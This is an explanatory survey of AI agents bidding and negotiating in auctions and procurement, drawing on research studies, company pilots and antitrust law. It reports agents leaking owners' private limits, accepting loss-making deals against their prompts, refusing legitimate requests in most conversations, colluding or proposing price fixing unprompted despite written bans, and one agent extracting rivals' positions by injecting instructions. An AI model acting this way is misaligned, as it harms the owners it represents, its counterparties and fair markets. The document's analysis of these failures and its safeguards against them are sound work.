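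*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) defines an auction as credible if the seller can't do better by breaking the rules in ways that always leave every bidder with an innocent explanation, meaning that what the bidder saw could have happened under the rules. The paper assumes that the seller communicates with each bidder privately. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and therefore what it owes, but a sealed second-price auction is not credible.

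Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They also cite a trade report that some online advertising auctions raised the minimum price after the bids came in.

Truthful bidding is no longer the best strategy if the seller cheats. When the seller always charges the winner its full bid, the auction is really a first-price auction, and a bidder with two rivals should bid two-thirds of its value. If all three bidders expect the seller to cheat with probability q, and their values are equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to a maximum, then

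equilibrium bid = value × 2 ÷ (2 + q)

At q = 0.5, that is 80% of value. GPT-5, which bid its exact value in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, would earn nothing against a seller who always cheats. GPT-4o, which tended to bid 88% of its value, would still make some profit.

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2021) tested this with people. Two buyers bid for an item that each valued at between 0 and 100. A third participant acted as the seller, saw the bids, and could charge the winner any price up to the winning bid and keep the money. The groups changed every round, so sellers couldn't build a reputation.

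| Auction | Theoretical bid, as a share of value | People's bids, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, seller must follow the rules | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Second-price, seller can overcharge | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Sellers often overcharged, but usually by less than they could have, and buyers only partly protected themselves. Both sides moved closer to first-price behaviour when the experiment had no official rules to break, and Dianat and Freer conclude from this that sellers dislike breaking rules. Software written to maximise revenue would not be held back by this dislike.

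A similar experiment with language models would be easy to run. It would show whether a model that recognises a second-price auction keeps bidding its full value after learning that the seller can change the price, or after many auctions in which the price was suspiciously close to its bid. The nearest evidence comes from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which studied a different kind of market, where sellers knew more than their customers about what they were selling. When both sides were language models, fraud was widespread because the buyers paid attention mostly to prices and didn't punish dishonesty enough.

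### What a rising price hides from the seller

In an ascending auction, the seller can call out fake bids, known as chandelier bids. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally do so. But the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder will go, so a fake bid risks losing the sale.

Suppose Cleo leaves at 20 and only Ben remains. As far as the seller knows, Ben's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 49. A fake bid that raises the price to 21 earns the seller 1 more with probability 28/29 and loses her 20 with probability 1/29, an average gain of 28 cents. If Cleo had left at 30 instead, the same trick would earn 1 with probability 18/19 and lose 30 with probability 1/19, an average loss of 63 cents.

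The gain from fake bids turns into a loss at 24.50, half the maximum value. An honest seller can get the same benefit by announcing beforehand that she won't sell below 24.50, which leaves her no reason to fake bids. Akbarpour and Li prove that an ascending auction with the right minimum price is credible. They also prove that, under certain conditions, it is the only credible format among the most profitable ones in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) reaches a similar result for sellers who bid under false names.

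The proof of this protection assumes private values. If the painting has a common value, Ben may take a fake bid as a sign that a rival thinks highly of it and raise his own estimate. Secrecy can also hurt the bidders. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026) show in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* that hiding from the seller how far the losing values lie below the price lets her inflate the price undetected. But revealing losing values would help others predict those bidders' bids in later auctions.

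Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when the seller's costs are private, even the most profitable first-price auction is not credible, while an ascending auction can be.

A clock auction protects a bidder only if the bidder answers yes or no at each price. GPT-5 mini failed to do this in Shah and colleagues' tests. An agent that tells the auctioneer to keep it in until 40 reveals the limit that the format is meant to hide, and a dishonest seller can then run the price up to 39.

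### Giving away the limit

An agent's limit is the most its owner will pay or the least its owner will accept. Liu measured how often agents reveal this limit, and what that costs, in 1,435 negotiations per model. Each agent negotiated against a program that made concessions by fixed rules. Once the agent stated its owner's limit, the program offered exactly that amount and made no further concessions.

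The table's last column shows the average share of the possible gain that each agent won for its owner. A deal at the limit counts as 0, and the best deal an agent could reach without breaking its duties counts as 1.

| Model | Stated the limit | Made a deal worse than the limit | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 2% | 1% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6% | 1% | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% | 0.12 |
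| Qwen3.5 27B | 33% | 5% | 0.16 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 48% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 80% | 3% | –0.01 |

Most of the models stayed within their client's limit much more reliably than they kept it secret. In one negotiation, the other side offered a credit of $140. Gemma 4 26B asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they reached an agreement "at or above $145." The deal closed at $145.

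Liu measured the effect of one such sentence with a simple program that negotiated well and won 0.70 of the possible gain. When the program also stated its limit, it won nothing. With two small language models, adding the sentence cut the gain by about 0.3, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it and in which the model hadn't already revealed the limit on its own.

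In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models, including commercial ones, against another language model that probed for secrets. In their used-car example, the buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and the seller's agent replies that she "would go as low as $12,000." Nine of the models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, revealed some secret in 12% of conversations on the main set of tasks and 18% on a fresh set. They revealed a private limit in 2% of conversations on the main set and 9% on the fresh set. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B almost never leaked anything, but they refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations on the main set and 82% on the fresh set. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so their results can't be combined into a single leak rate.

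Agents sometimes reveal information without being asked. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes failures in which the agent added an unrequested supporting fact to a legitimate request.

Telling agents to keep secrets can lead to fewer deals. Li and Shi wrote a set of rules for agents, one of which says that public offers must stay inside the private limit. Qwen3.5-9B broke fewer duties when Liu gave it these rules, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Software that checked each deal before it became binding stopped nearly all unauthorised deals, but it didn't stop leaks because it didn't check the messages.

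A leaked limit is harmful only if the other side uses it, and language models seem bad at that. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over groceries with copies of themselves. Both sides named a price at the same time, and once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range.

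With all five models, the informed side got less than half of the gain, though in theory it should get most of it. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 sellers got 28% of the gain and GPT-5.5 sellers got 41%. The informed agents opened with milder offers and conceded more. The uninformed agents often opened with prices that the other side could never have accepted, which moved the final price in their favor.

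This weakness may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it became better at bargaining and less honest. A company could also use ordinary software to exploit a leaked limit, as Liu's program did.

Some agents also accept prices beyond their own limits. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer accepted a price of 55 for an item it valued at 41.40, even though its private reasoning showed that the difference was negative.

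## What does this mean for handing procurement and negotiation to AI?

Companies can reasonably let current language models handle small, routine purchases if ordinary software enforces the limits. Letting them handle large or unusual contracts is much harder to justify. GPT-5 bids perfectly in a textbook second-price auction, but a supplier's agent must also decide what to offer and how much to add to its costs, and a buyer's agent often has to bargain with a single seller. Models still miss out on a lot of money in both tasks.

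### Auctions where the lowest bid wins

A buyer can run a reverse auction, in which suppliers bid to do a job and the lowest bid wins. Suppose a city wants a roof repaired, and the job would cost Ana 20, Ben 30 and Cleo 40.

Under second-price rules, the winner receives the second-lowest bid. Bidding truthfully now means bidding the supplier's cost, and it is still a dominant strategy. If everyone bids their cost, Ana gets the job and receives 30. She would receive the same 30 if she asked for 25, and she would lose the job to Ben if she asked for 35. If Ben asked for 15 to beat her, he would receive 20 for work that costs him 30.

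Under first-price rules, the winner receives its own bid, so a supplier has to add a markup, just as a buyer has to shade. If there are n suppliers and their costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to M,

equilibrium bid = cost + (M − cost) ÷ n

| Supplier | Cost | Second-price bid | First-price equilibrium bid (M = 60) | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 33.33 | 13.33 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 40.00 | 10.00 |
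| Cleo | 40 | 40 | 46.67 | 6.67 |

The city pays 30 under one rule and 33.33 under the other, though both average 30 over many auctions.

The supplier with the lowest cost should add the largest markup, so the common habit of adding a fixed percentage to cost works badly here. If Ana adds 10% and bids 22 against two rivals who bid at equilibrium, she wins 90% of the time but earns an average of only 1.81 per auction. Her equilibrium bid wins 44% of the time and earns an average of 5.93.

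In procurement, the winner's curse affects suppliers. When they have to estimate what a job will cost, the one that underestimates it most tends to win, and the buyer suffers too if that supplier cuts corners or walks away. Fradkin and Krishnan's software-repair auctions hint that a buyer who simply takes the lowest bid from AI agents may be choosing the most optimistic one. The overconfident Gemini 3 Pro won far more jobs than the underconfident GPT-5.2, although both were equally good at the work.

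### Visa's test of merchants

Customers rarely choose on price alone. In Visa Research's Bazaar, the closest test so far to real commerce, merchants bid a product and a price together. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, one language model competes with three simple programs for 24 simulated customers over about 80 rounds.

In each round, every merchant sends every customer a sealed offer with a price and a product. Each product has three features, each set at one of five levels, so there are 125 possible products. The customer takes the offer whose value to them most exceeds its price. The model is given its own costs but not the customers' preferences, and after each auction it is told only who won and with what offer. Each program specialises in one feature that it can supply cheaply, and changes its price after wins and losses. Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers swap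 their tastes for two of the features, without announcement.

The researchers score each model by regret, the profit it missed. Suppose a product costs the model $77.50 to supply and is worth $90 to the customer, and the best rival offer would leave the customer $5 better off. The model could have charged just under $85 and earned almost $7.50. If it charged $80, it won the customer but missed almost $5 by charging too little. If it charged $86, it lost the customer and missed the full profit of almost $7.50. The actual profit plus both kinds of regret equals the most the model could have earned with hindsight.

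| Model | Profit | Auctions won | Profit per win | Missed by charging too little | Missed by losing | Share of hindsight profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra-high effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 | $3,628 | $2,678 | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 | $4,264 | $1,565 | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 | $5,058 | $1,570 | 22.5% |
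| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking off | $1,001 | 55.1% | $0.99 | $3,945 | $5,197 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 | $3,054 | $7,703 | 2.5% |

The number of customers a selling agent wins is a poor measure of its performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro won the most customers, while Claude Opus 4.6 made the most money. Their difference in profit could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4 at high effort also won more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly earned less.

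With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost fewer customers it could have won, but it missed more profit by charging too little. Some of that extra missed profit arose simply because a merchant that wins more auctions has more chances to underprice.

No merchant could earn the full hindsight profit, because the calculation assumes that the merchant knows each customer's tastes and the rivals' offers. It also treats those offers as fixed, although the three rival programs would have cut their prices if they had kept losing. Thompson sampling, a standard learning program, is a better benchmark. It earned $1,426 using only win-or-loss feedback, and outearned the basic versions of six of the eleven models.

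GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved fastest in the early rounds, but after the change in tastes, their win rates with the affected customers ended about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its peak. The models recorded the losses in their notes within a few rounds, but the ones that failed to recover settled on one new theory and kept adjusting it when they should have dropped it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE" at the top of one of its price lists.

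Running costs matter as well. One run cost about $890 in computing with Claude Opus 4.6 and $186 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the simulated profits had been real dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have come out ahead.

### Why bargaining has no right price

With a single seller, no rival bid settles the price. Suppose a machine costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer. Both gain at any price between 60 and 100, so theorists need extra assumptions to pick one. In the standard model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each side cares less about a deal the longer it takes. If the side that offers first puts a weight of d₁ on a gain one round later, and the other side a weight of d₂,

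first side's share of the gain = (1 − d₂) ÷ (1 − d₁ × d₂)

| Buyer's weight on the next round | Seller's weight | Price if the buyer offers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 78.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 93.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 62.50 |

The right price changes by more than 30 depending on how patient each side is, and in real negotiations neither side knows how patient the other is. Patience is even harder to define for two programs that exchange offers within seconds. A researcher can still check whether the agents reach a deal when both could gain, and whether either accepts a loss.

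The simplest bargaining experiment is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. In theory, the proposer should offer almost nothing, since the other player gains by accepting any amount above zero. In experiments, people offer slightly more than 40% on average, partly because others reject low offers.

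*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models on this game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The average offer ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% when playing for itself, but about 20% when the prompt asked it to advise a person. Anyone who deploys a model as a negotiator should test it with the exact prompt it will be given.

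Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models could have kept a lot more money. How much more depends on what the other side would accept. If people reject anything under 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, a proposer who offers 25% keeps 75%, one who offers half keeps 50%, and one who offers 7.5% gets nothing. So GPT-5 mini, the model closest to the theory, would do badly against such people. The models were also asked only how much to propose and why, not to earn as much as possible, so a generous offer isn't necessarily a mistake. Five of the six were small or mid-sized models that anyone can download, and a company would probably use a stronger one.

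In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) did give their agents a profit goal. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller made a product for 30 that the buyer could resell for 60, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain, but took about three rounds, while theory predicts one or two.

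The weakest models often agreed to deals that lost them money. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the prompt told agents to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

How the agents split the gain depended on which company made the model. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer got 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max was one of the three strongest models, but it kept only 27% of the gain when selling to the other companies' flagships. Liang and Xu describe Qwen3-Max as passively adding a margin to its costs.

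Other tests also suggest that models bargain too timidly. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated shop and bought from suppliers with a fixed minimum price. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.60, and no model pushed a supplier down to its cost. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models mostly ignored their bargaining power. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and as a buyer, o4-mini conceded most when it held the advantage.

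### When one side has the better agent

People may soon bargain through agents of unequal quality. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that users with weaker agents lose significant sums to stronger ones in simulated consumer deals. The best evidence with real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026).

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents traded for them in an office marketplace without asking for approval. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market as an experiment. In two of the four versions, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

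For the same item, sellers with an Opus agent received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with one paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed the difference between the models. They saw the results of all four versions without knowing which model had acted for them, and they rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a split that chance could easily produce. An ordinary customer would see only one result, with nothing to compare it to. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has an interest in this finding, but the random assignment makes the finding credible.

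Stronger agents don't always bargain better, as Qwen3-Max's results show. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively doesn't seem to help much either. In Anthropic's market, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sales or prices after controlling for sellers' asking prices. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes an MIT competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which warm agents consistently beat ruthless ones. One high performer got rivals to reveal their private positions by injecting instructions into the conversation.

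### What companies already do

Walmart, which has more than 100,000 suppliers, is the best-documented case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) reports that about 20% of these suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because hiring more human buyers would have cost more than it gained.

In a 2021 pilot, Walmart invited 100 of these small suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reports that 64% reached a deal, against a target of 20%, and that deals took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and got longer payment terms. A Walmart executive co-wrote the account behind these figures. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, which credits Forbes, gives later figures of 68% of suppliers reaching a deal and 3% savings.

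These savings are small, but so are the contracts. On a $50,000 contract, 1.5% is $750, which would hardly pay for a human buyer's time, so the software only had to do better than no negotiation at all. It also worked within preset limits on what it could concede, and the pilot came before the current generation of language models. The pilot is therefore better evidence for automated bargaining within fixed limits than for agents without them. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business-school case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots, also reports difficulties in maintaining relationships with suppliers.

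Companies differ in how much they let the software decide. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance contracts. Revilla and Saenz mention significant savings at Vodafone but give no figures. Liang and Xu list Boeing and BP as customers of similar services, citing the vendors' own websites. None of these accounts mentions a government agency that lets a model bid or negotiate.

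Shoppers are getting agents too. In October 2026, Walmart introduced tools that let AI agents complete purchases, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* reports that customers will be able to cap an agent's spending and revoke its access.

### What the law says about agents that rig bids

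In bid rigging, competing bidders agree on who will win or at what price. In the United States it is a crime under the Sherman Act, and prosecutors don't have to prove that it raised prices. Individuals face up to ten years in prison. But the law requires an agreement, so rivals who watch each other's prices and separately decide to hold back aren't breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that invites a competitor to collude, even if the competitor refuses.

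Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a wider category that covers contacts in which rivals reduce their uncertainty about each other's plans. Firms may still adapt on their own to what they see rivals do. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

In both the US and Europe, the law roughly separates the two kinds of coordination seen in the experiments. It forbids people to do what sellers' agents do when they exchange price floors by chat, but probably not what GPT-5.2 agents do when they match each other's price cuts without messages. Agents could blur this distinction by signalling through their bids. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal scholars already worry about telling parallel conduct from agreement when algorithms set prices.

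A company may be liable for its agent's collusion even if nobody told the agent to collude. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee, so the firm that uses it is responsible for what it does. In the 2016 case *VM Remonts*, about a Latvian tender for school meals, an outside adviser had used one bidder's offer to prepare the offers of two others. The EU's Court of Justice held that a bidder is liable for such an adviser if it controlled the adviser, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. Published experiments in which agents propose price fixing unprompted make the risk easier to foresee. In the United States, criminal cases depend on intent, and courts have barely begun to consider whose intent counts when software makes the agreement.

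Most recent legal action concerns rivals that share pricing software. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing program. In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement under which RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. Since January 2026, a California law has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Its definition covers tools that use competitors' data to influence prices, so the law could apply to two suppliers whose agents run on the same model and read each other's past bids. Using the same model is not in itself an offence under any of these rules.

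Writing the law into the prompt may not be enough to prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of agents act as firms that choose how much of several goods to produce, and looked for signs that they were dividing the market. Without rules, half of the 90 runs showed severe collusion. A written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement. The share of runs with severe collusion fell to 5.6% when a separate program watched the market and penalized signs of coordination, without rewriting the agents' decisions.

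### Choices for buyers and platforms

A buyer with several possible suppliers should usually run an auction before trying to improve its bargaining. In the roof example, with costs anywhere from 0 to 60, the average second-price payment is 40 with two suppliers, 30 with three and 24 with four. Finding a fourth supplier saves 20%, far more than Walmart's 1.5% to 3%. Real suppliers' costs are less spread out, so the gain would be smaller, but it doesn't depend on how skilled anyone's agent is.

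Second-price rules suit suppliers' agents that run on recent models, as long as the agents have the suppliers' costs and bid on the assumption that the buyer will apply the rule. Under first-price rules, agents also have to choose the right markup, and the Visa results suggest that many would charge too little. Low prices benefit the buyer unless a supplier can't deliver at the price it bid. A clock auction may help suppliers whose agents run on older models.

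Hard limits belong in ordinary software. A program that compares each contract with the owner's costs would have caught the loss-making deals that weak models accepted in almost a fifth of Liang and Xu's negotiations. Liu found that agents often reveal a limit they know. A company can avoid this by giving the agent a target price and keeping the true limit in the checking program. The other side could still find the limit by making repeated offers and seeing which ones the program blocks, so the number of offers needs a cap too.

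Buyers should test agents on their bids. A company can make up a few hundred tenders with known costs, have the agent bid, and measure how much money it loses compared with bidding correctly. Reading the agent's reasons is no substitute, and Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's stated rationale doesn't reliably show how it arrived at an offer. The company should repeat the test whenever the model or the wording changes. In Visa Research's Bazaar, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking off earned about a third of what its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, earned. For bargaining, where there is no right price, a company can have two agents negotiate the same simulated deals and compare the results, as Anthropic did.

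Suppliers that use the same model pose a different problem because their agents may submit identical bids, a classic warning sign of bid rigging, without any contact. Cahyono's five GPT-6-Luna sellers bid identically even after losing all memory of their conversations. A buyer can limit the damage with a maximum price. In the roof example, a ceiling of 45 would stop suppliers from all asking for 60 and would leave the city without an affordable bid in only 1.6% of auctions. A platform can block messages between rivals' agents and record any contact. US federal tenders have long required bidders to certify that they set their prices independently, and a supplier could hardly do so honestly if its agent talks with a rival's.

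The case against delegation is strongest for purchases where a mistake is expensive and hard to spot. In Pan and colleagues' simulated shop, where models ran the whole business, 51% of the runs lost money, and only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital in every run. People with weaker agents in Anthropic's market got worse deals without noticing. If an agent makes an illegal agreement, its owner may be legally responsible. A buyer that depends on a supplier for years may also lose more from a damaged relationship than it gains from a better price. For such contracts, the Maersk arrangement makes more sense, where software prepares the offers and a person decides whether to sign.
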